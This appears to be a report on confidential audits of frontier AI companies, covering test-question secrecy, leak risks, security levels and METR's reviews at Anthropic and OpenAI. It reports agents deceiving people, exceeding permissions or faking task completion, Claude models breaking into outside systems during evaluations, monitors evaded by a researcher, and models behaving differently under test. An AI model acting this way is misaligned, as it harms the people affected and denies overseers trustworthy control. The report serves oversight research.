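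The paper acknowledges that the 2026 tests fell short of this standard. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, because rewriting all of it to use open functions would have taken too much engineering, but agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service checked the signed hashes. An enclave's main safeguard is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break it. In these tests, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the principle of a double-blind test suggests.

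That was probably a reasonable risk for a trial, as Google would have gained little by stealing the questions, but a government would have more to gain from cheating on a treaty. Even if the software were perfect, users would have to trust the closed code in the lowest layers of Intel's or AMD's chips. Trask and colleagues point out that this code is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one of them. This would not reassure the Chinese government if it suspected that American intelligence agencies knew of a flaw in every copy.

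### Why keep test questions secret?

A model can train on a test's questions even if nobody means to cheat, because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet sends the questions to the developer in readable form. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but they may still do so by mistake. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had trained on leaked test questions. MLCommons therefore keeps some of its questions in reserve, and AVERI used questions that had never been put to any model.

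Keeping test questions secret does not prevent every kind of gaming. Trask and colleagues also mention a company that privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, and published only the best score. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would still be about two points above the true level on average. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to limit the number of attempts or publish every score.

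Secrecy also makes it hard to challenge a result. Google could see neither the questions nor its model's answers in the 2026 tests, so it could not have known whether a bad result came from a dangerous answer, a badly written question or a grading mistake. Governments would have more reason to worry, because a rival could write a test designed to make the other side fail, or one whose answers revealed how the other side had trained its model.

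Governments also hide how well they can spy, because a target that learns what gave it away will stop doing that thing. In August 2019 Donald Trump tweeted a very sharp picture of a damaged Iranian launch pad, and amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which American satellite had taken it. A government that detects a violation through secret intelligence may therefore be certain of it but unable to prove it to anyone else. It can sometimes avoid this problem by using the intelligence only to decide which site to inspect, then gathering the evidence through the agreed inspection method.

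Evaluators could similarly publish the subjects a test covers, the grading rules, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed, and keep only the questions secret. The questions are then like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, although writing good new ones takes much longer than changing a key. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification.

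Releasing test questions later could offset some of the drawbacks of keeping them secret. The evaluator could publish a hash of the questions before a test and release the questions when it retires them. Anyone could then confirm that the evaluator had not changed them after seeing the results, and judge whether they were fair. To save work, the evaluator could release a random tenth of the questions each year and replace only those. It could never safely publish questions that contain knowledge useful for making biological weapons, but experts from both sides could read the retired ones in a secure room.

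## What could leak, and do auditors add to the danger?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a dispute in which auditors ask for more access to AI models and companies resist because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. A leak could let criminals run a dangerous model, or it might only tell a competitor when the next product comes out. The danger an auditor adds depends on which secrets the auditor sees and how easily those secrets could leak.

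### Five kinds of secret

| Secret | Whom a leak would harm | How it could get out | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The public and the owner | Someone copies a very large file | Stopping the transfer before it finishes |
| Algorithmic secrets | The owner, and possibly the public | A conversation, a short message, a glimpse of a screen | The recipient may lack the chips to use them, and rivals may find the same method anyway |
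| Capability levels and release plans | Mainly the owner | A careless remark, or even a denial | The information loses most of its value once the model is on sale |
| Security weaknesses | The public and the owner | Test reports, or access to a model's safeguards | Fixing the weakness |
| Knowledge useful for weapons | Mainly the public | Test questions, or answers from a model without safeguards | Very little |

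Stolen weights are dangerous immediately, because the thief can run the model and strip out its safety training. But they are also the easiest of these secrets to contain, because the files are so large. If a company limited its servers' outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about three months, while a page describing how to train it would take a fraction of a second.

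*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) is mainly about that difference. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to share in casual conversation, such as the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer architecture behind today's language models. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Somebody who steals a method can use it in every model they train afterwards, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers.

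People disagree about whether the public loses when a method leaks. If a general efficiency improvement leaks, its owner loses a lead, and people who worry about concentrated power may even welcome its spread. The RAND researchers suggest paying particular attention to techniques that improve a finished model. These are often cheap, so a small group could apply them to a model it had downloaded.

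If developers learn how capable a rival's unreleased model is, they may race more safely or more recklessly, and this is the main way such a leak affects the public. The harm to the model's owner is clearer, because competitors can time their releases and set their prices in response.

Leaked details of weaknesses can do wider damage. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters learn how to get past those filters. A criminal with that knowledge could misuse the version on sale. One who knew of a flaw in the company's network could use it to reach all the company's other secrets. Unlike other kinds of secret, these details become nearly useless once the company fixes the problem.

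If knowledge useful for making weapons leaked, the company would be embarrassed, but its market position would hardly change. The public would bear nearly all of the harm, and nobody could undo it. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for this kind of knowledge, even though the company has the least commercial reason to protect it.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which rates a company's security by the strongest attacker it could probably keep out. The 2026 study reproduces the scale:

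| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | What those attackers can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million (an employee has less money but better access) |
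| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Even for SL5, RAND says only that a system could plausibly stop most such operations.

The leading developers were at roughly SL3 in the first half of 2026, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That would protect them from criminals but not from a determined state. The essay credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed in *Security* that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. These are outsiders' estimates, and Thiergart noted that no company states its level publicly. Nobody seems to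 think any developer has reached SL5, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as beyond current best practice.

RAND's scale measures attackers by their people and money, and AI has changed how much both can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the typical time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Defenders have AI too, but ten criminals with good AI agents may now be able to defeat defences that a company built in 2024 to stop ten criminals.

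The 2026 study adds a separate five-level scale for algorithmic secrets, because a company could guard its weights well but its methods badly. It lists 44 ways to steal a method. Six are new to the RAND framework, including looking over somebody's shoulder and getting an employee to reveal secrets in conversation.

The main defence is to divide the work into compartments so that few people know the whole of anything important. At level 2, this means informally limiting information to the teams that need it. At level 5, nobody could work across the most sensitive compartments, and researchers might have to live on site. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that such measures would reduce productivity a lot, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

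An auditor checking the whole company would need to cross those compartments. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, which therefore suits companies' current security better than the security companies would need against a hostile state.

### Is every auditor one more way in?

How much auditors add to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose 1,000 employees know a training method, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5%. Ten auditors, each ten times as likely to leak as an employee, would raise it to 10.4%. But if the company had told only 20 employees, the same ten auditors would raise the chance from 0.2% to 1.2%. The risk of leaks is therefore a weak objection to auditors for a company that shares its methods widely, but it gets stronger as the company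 tightens its own security.

Auditors can also be unusually attractive targets, since those who work for several developers hold secrets from all of them. Charnock and colleagues mention that an evaluator could also pick up know-how at one company and unintentionally carry it to a rival. Employees do this too when they change jobs. The experts in the RAND study thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

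The evaluator METR has described its precautions against leaks. As of February 2026, it sorted its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only one project's members could see. The names of documents and chat channels include the level, so staff don't have to remember it. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff avoid naming the developer even among colleagues who know. Only researchers on that evaluation can use the model or read its answers.

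Much of METR's policy covers what staff say in conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They learn that saying "we don't have access to that one" can reveal which models METR does have. They also learn that betting on a prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. METR also restricts which devices and programs can reach its systems, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

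These precautions did not prevent two security incidents in the following months, which METR (2026) described in August. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an AI-written app that was supposed to require a login. A bug silently turned the login off. An attacker found the site, got one of the agents to reveal its API key (a code that lets a program use a company's models), and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the models' developer had given METR free credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and the key had no spending limit.

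The key worked only for models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. METR's practice of limiting access by project seems to have contained the damage, though its rules about personal servers had been too loose.

The May incident came closer to exposing a developer's secrets. Hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models scanned METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. Around the same time, METR accidentally left open a way to query a database behind its public website. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some sensitive material. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it.

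METR believes nobody stole that material. The hackers had tried the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. It thought it highly unlikely that they could have found and downloaded the sensitive transcripts without causing an error. METR reached this conclusion itself, with a security firm it hired. It has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications to separate systems.

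Neither incident could have leaked a model's weights, which METR does not list among the kinds of company data it handles. However, a thief who stole a key to an unreleased model could use the model until somebody cancelled the key.

Evaluators can also add risk when no hacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while using one, and then broke into the systems of three organisations.

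### The exposure that companies already have

AI companies let many other outsiders into their systems, often with less scrutiny than an auditor would get. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A month earlier, Anthropic had revealed the model's existence too soon by misconfiguring its website software, and then accidentally published the source code of its Claude Code tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists all three incidents, along with a hacker's reported theft of information from OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

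A further breach, made public in October, came through Anthropic's suppliers. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, was looking for flaws under an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders to report them. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then tried business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and their AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

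The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers. They also reached Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Anthropic said that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers, but had not reached any source code or model weights.

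The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, head of security at another AI company, called the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the *Washington Post*'s account.

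The safety of the weights and code is only partly reassuring, because a valuable training method might fit in a Slack message. None of these accounts says that Cathedral found one, but the messages were a plausible place to look. An auditor who never entered Anthropic's offices would not have affected this breach.

In publicly known cases, suppliers, contractors and the companies' own mistakes have exposed more than auditors have. That does not show that auditors are safer per person, since there are far fewer of them and most have had limited access. Successful spies would also try to keep their work from becoming public. But a company that lets dozens of software suppliers connect to its internal messages has a weak case for refusing a few vetted auditors on security grounds alone.

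### What safer access costs an audit

**Working on the developer's premises** keeps documents off the auditor's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the company lend auditors monitored laptops, and Charnock and colleagues add document rooms, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. These measures make files harder to copy, but auditors can still remember what they see. The company also has to provide staff to supervise, and auditors have less time and may have to work without their usual tools.

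METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, shows how restricted on-site access can be. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers had six days on site and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved. METR had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts (METR, 2026). Most of these limits had little to do with working on site. The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, all of which they could do in the developer's offices.

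**Access without copies** lets auditors send questions to a model, and perhaps observe some of its internal calculations, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A strict version would keep the transcripts there too, which would have prevented METR's May exposure. But auditors could then re-examine the evidence only if the developer preserved it unchanged. The access may still leak details of the model's architecture through the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

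Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor loses by seeing less of a model. They trained small neural networks to do three audit tasks, and varied each network's size, the number of examples it had, and how much of the audited model it could see.

Seeing inside a simple classifier barely helped in estimating whether it favoured one group over another. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more, because the bias shows up in the classifier's answers.

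The auditor had to see inside the model to catch a developer that secretly returned the model's answer to a different question. The score was how often the auditing network rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the auditor saw only the model's final answers, the score stayed at about 0.5 however much data it had. The score rose by 0.19 on average when the auditor could see everything the researchers tested.

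The third task was detecting lies by four large language models. Access to only the layer of calculations closest to the output raised the score by an average of 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Using 100 examples with that layer gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than using 3,000 examples without it.

A developer might therefore allow a useful lie-detection audit by revealing one layer and withholding the rest. But even with full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the auditing network had not been trained on. Other audits may need much more access. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

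**Giving fewer people more access** reduces the number who could leak information and makes it practical to vet each of them thoroughly. The team also has less expertise, however, and fewer people to notice a colleague's mistake. Each auditor knows more, so a spy would gain more by recruiting one. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions the opposite approach, in which different auditors examine different parts of the company. No single auditor could then reveal everything, but they might miss problems that are visible only when someone compares the parts. For example, one auditor might see a large training run in the computing records while another reads a risk assessment that omits it.

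**Automated checks** can avoid showing the secrets to people. Secure enclaves already do this for some tests, though Charnock and colleagues say the tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient at large scale. An AI inspector could do things a fixed program can't, such as asking an engineer why a log is missing. But the RAND researchers warn that AI tools with broad access to a company's code may reveal material to people who don't have permission to see it. An AI inspector that had read everything would need to be guarded as carefully as the secrets until its memory was reliably erased.

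## How do confidential audits inside AI companies work?

Before an audit begins, the auditor and the AI company agree on what the auditor may see, which of the auditor's colleagues may also see it, and what the company can remove from the published findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted such terms when they let the evaluator METR examine how they were using AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

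### One audit from start to finish

METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and later accounts by its staff describe the process:

1. METR planned the argument it expected to make about the risk, and wrote a questionnaire to gather the facts it needed.
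2. Each company answered questions about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast it was making progress.
3. Each company also let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. It could have the rest removed or made anonymous.
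6. METR wrote one public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small corrections and additions after hearing from them.

The companies could withhold facts, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR called this an improvement, since some companies had previously required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

However, any company could leave silently any time before it approved the use of its information. A company that received an alarming private report could therefore have withdrawn without readers learning that it had taken part. There is no public sign that a fifth company did this, but the published report would not show it.

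METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided for itself what counted as important. It acknowledged that companies had cut several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that these cuts did not lead to a warning. Readers learn from the statement that METR knew of no hidden fact that would change its conclusions, but not how much the companies removed.

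METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one very hard to find or shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

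The companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, though their quality varied. To test one of them, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks under a separate arrangement that an Anthropic employee had initiated. The researcher played a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An outsider with access only to Anthropic's products could not have discovered either fact.

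Some other evidence depended on the companies' own statements. Reading a model's chain of thought is a good way to monitor it only if the model does its difficult thinking there. All four companies told METR that they did not use designs that would let a model do long reasoning outside its chain of thought. METR could test how well models performed without written reasoning, but it had to rely on the companies' descriptions of their designs.

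METR published the report on 19 May, two months after the period it covered. METR expected agents to be able to start more robust rogue deployments within months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR had already said that such assessments should be periodic, and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

### What secrecy cost the auditors

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process at METR, described its frustrations on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Evaluators have to explain in advance how each piece of information they want to publish is closely tied to the risk they are studying, so every question on METR's list needed an obvious connection to that risk.

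This worked for dangers that METR already knew about, such as a model that reasons in a form people cannot read. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, and such a description might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

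Contacts at each company passed their answers to METR's questionnaire up to their superiors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. During the test inside Anthropic, that group was one researcher, who could not discuss the evidence even with his own manager. Once the companies had finished their redactions, the group could talk to more of its peers, who raised many considerations it had missed. It was too late to build the investigation around them because METR had already chosen its questions.

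The companies had good reasons for some of this. A detailed description of a training process would contain many of the algorithmic secrets that rivals most want, and an engineer who answers without preparation may make mistakes as well as reveal too much. But a lawyer who corrects an answer can also make it vaguer. Cotra was supporting a proposal for far greater openness, so she had a reason to emphasize the drawbacks of secrecy. However, she was describing the weaknesses of her own project, which makes her account more believable.

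### Reviewing a company's own case

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was low, and METR looked for faults in the argument.

| | Sabotage review, October 2025 | Sabotage review, March 2026 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
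| Who made the case | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR |
| What METR saw | The unredacted report, internal documents, answers to questions, and one employee in an interview | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal models and answers from four companies |
| What the company could do to METR's text | Check it for confidential information | Redact it, or veto publication altogether | Withhold its own non-public information, or leave the project |
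| METR's view of the company's redactions | Justified on balance | Reasonable, but part of one passage could be public | None mattered to the conclusions unless the text said so |

For the first review, Anthropic sent METR both the full report and the version it meant to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed what the cuts covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Most of the cuts concerned how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut in the public text, so readers could tell which passages were incomplete.

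One set of cuts did matter to METR's conclusions. Anthropic had removed its estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Claude Opus 4, which helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR agreed that the figure should stay secret, but asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed. The published report then mentioned that METR had seen an estimate. METR had access to the full text but said it had not been able to verify the estimate directly, so it had to rely on Anthropic's figure.

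METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide abilities relevant to the assessment. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

Anthropic first indicated to METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure is a concern because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an auditor who accepted it would have based the review on a mistake.

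To check the answers independently, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and although it noticed no substantial inconsistencies, a single interview is weak evidence. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew an answer was wrong and were willing to say so, one randomly chosen interviewee would have a 20% chance of exposing the error, and ten would together have an 89% chance.

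The second review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its draft report with METR on 11 February 2026, received METR's criticisms two weeks later, and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version and recommended the review of the original (METR, 2026). The other review was mostly a shorter copy, because Anthropic's revisions had dealt with two significant issues and several minor ones. With both reviews, readers can see which weaknesses Anthropic fixed only after METR had pointed them out. The October review gave only the number of issues, 23 in an earlier version and 12 in the final one.

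Anthropic made five redactions this time, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought publishing the five passages would add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the other information it had given METR privately.

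Anthropic privately told METR, for example, that its experiments with one test of covert misbehaviour had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but METR also thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's text before publication. This led to no changes in October 2025. In March, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic could also have blocked METR's entire review, a power METR wants companies to give up. But METR was free to say throughout that it was conducting the review, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published. They had no such safeguard with the Frontier Risk Report, which allowed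 companies to withdraw silently.

METR agreed both times that the risk was very low, but it was less comfortable with the case for Opus 4.6. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was public, and it wouldn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally, which is where a confidential review would be most valuable.

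### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for comparing audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, once advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI and now runs AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in Google's secure-enclave tests.

Level 1 is a time-limited test with restricted access, which Fortune (2026) compared to the external evaluations that AI companies already allow. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Levels 2 and 3 give progressively more confidence, but auditors would need more non-public information and more independence in gathering it. Level 4 is continuous checking meant to withstand deception, and would provide what The Decoder describes as "treaty-grade" assurance.

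A Level 1 auditor might need only permission to send a model questions and read some company documents. That access would do little to solve the "Volkswagen problem" that Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed, named after the carmaker whose diesel engines recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI company could likewise swap in a better-behaved model for the audit. A model might also recognise a test and behave well without anyone at the company intending it, and METR thought this could have weakened Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6.

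To rule out deliberate deception, auditors might choose which training runs to examine, read the original logs, and check the model's hash. The audit the paper describes also covers information security, internal use of AI, and how the company makes safety decisions, because a thorough test of a model achieves little if managers ignore the result.

METR's work for the Frontier Risk Report seems to have gone beyond Level 1, since METR read raw chains of thought, learned how companies monitored their agents, and assessed companies instead of individual products. But it was far from Level 4, because the companies wrote their own answers and could leave at any time.

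### Whom the auditor depends on

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. AVERI relies on donations. When AVERI launched in January 2026, The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presented these donors as insiders who wanted more accountability, but they could also own shares that would lose value after a damaging audit.

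An auditor that refuses payment avoids one kind of pressure, but the company still controls access. METR lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, and its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without company involvement. The weights of the DeepSeek and Qwen models are public, so METR can test them without permission. METR could also test a released version of Claude as an ordinary customer, but it would not see unreleased models, internal monitoring or the full chain of thought.

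METR said that it offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions partly because it needed good relationships with the companies. It said it also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR had some reason not to compare the companies, since comparing their capabilities could encourage them to race, as some of the models of competition suggest. But a safety comparison would have helped customers and governments put pressure on the worst performer, and METR protected that company by leaving it out.

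METR publishes serious criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". So an auditor can criticize a company publicly and keep its access, at least when it endorses the company's main conclusion. METR has not yet tested whether a company would keep cooperating after METR publicly rejected that conclusion.

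### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who can explain what they are looking at. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog post by Mowshowitz, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s first report, in which unnamed sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said it had found they mishandled sensitive information.

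The researchers replied publicly on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. In the same post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

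Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets and denied having leaked any. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. They said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

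OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and did not publish its evidence. It also said that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation when it spoke to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. METR declined to comment.

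Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI might have evidence about former employees that it cannot fairly publish, or its reasons might be a pretext. Or Korbak might have broken a rule in good faith, since the letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says OpenAI was still writing its policies for it. A company with valuable secrets can't let each employee decide what to tell an auditor. But employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably tell auditors less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations.

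They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI has not stopped working with METR. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo is to have six people working inside the company for four months.

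In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's agreements with evaluators and its choice of partners, but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September. He also thought that Goodfire, whose main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, looked more like a contractor than an auditor.

Apollo's terms address some of the weaknesses of the earlier audits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

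The terms for conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate statement out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence. In that case, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

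## What can the public conclude from an audit whose evidence is secret?

In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could check only part of the reasoning behind this conclusion.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and how much of any change came from using AI to do AI research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anybody has prepared for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done from 12 August to 29 October. As usual, METR took no payment. The work required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates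 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the evidence it saw. The evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and Anthropic's spending on its own AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic decided that relevant information was too sensitive to show METR.

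Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but it also made METR depend on the company to find and explain much of the evidence.

METR's main estimates were:

| What METR estimated | Central figure | Uncertainty |
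|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Two possible explanations for the lower figure |
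| Share of the current speed-up that is due to AI | Perhaps 80% | "Substantially uncertain", in Bot Mutiny's summary |

The first figure is METR's overall judgement, and it applies only to well-specified tasks whose results a computer can grade. The second is a statistical estimate from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate's confidence interval assumes one way of analysing the data. When METR analysed the data in other ways, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly sped up.

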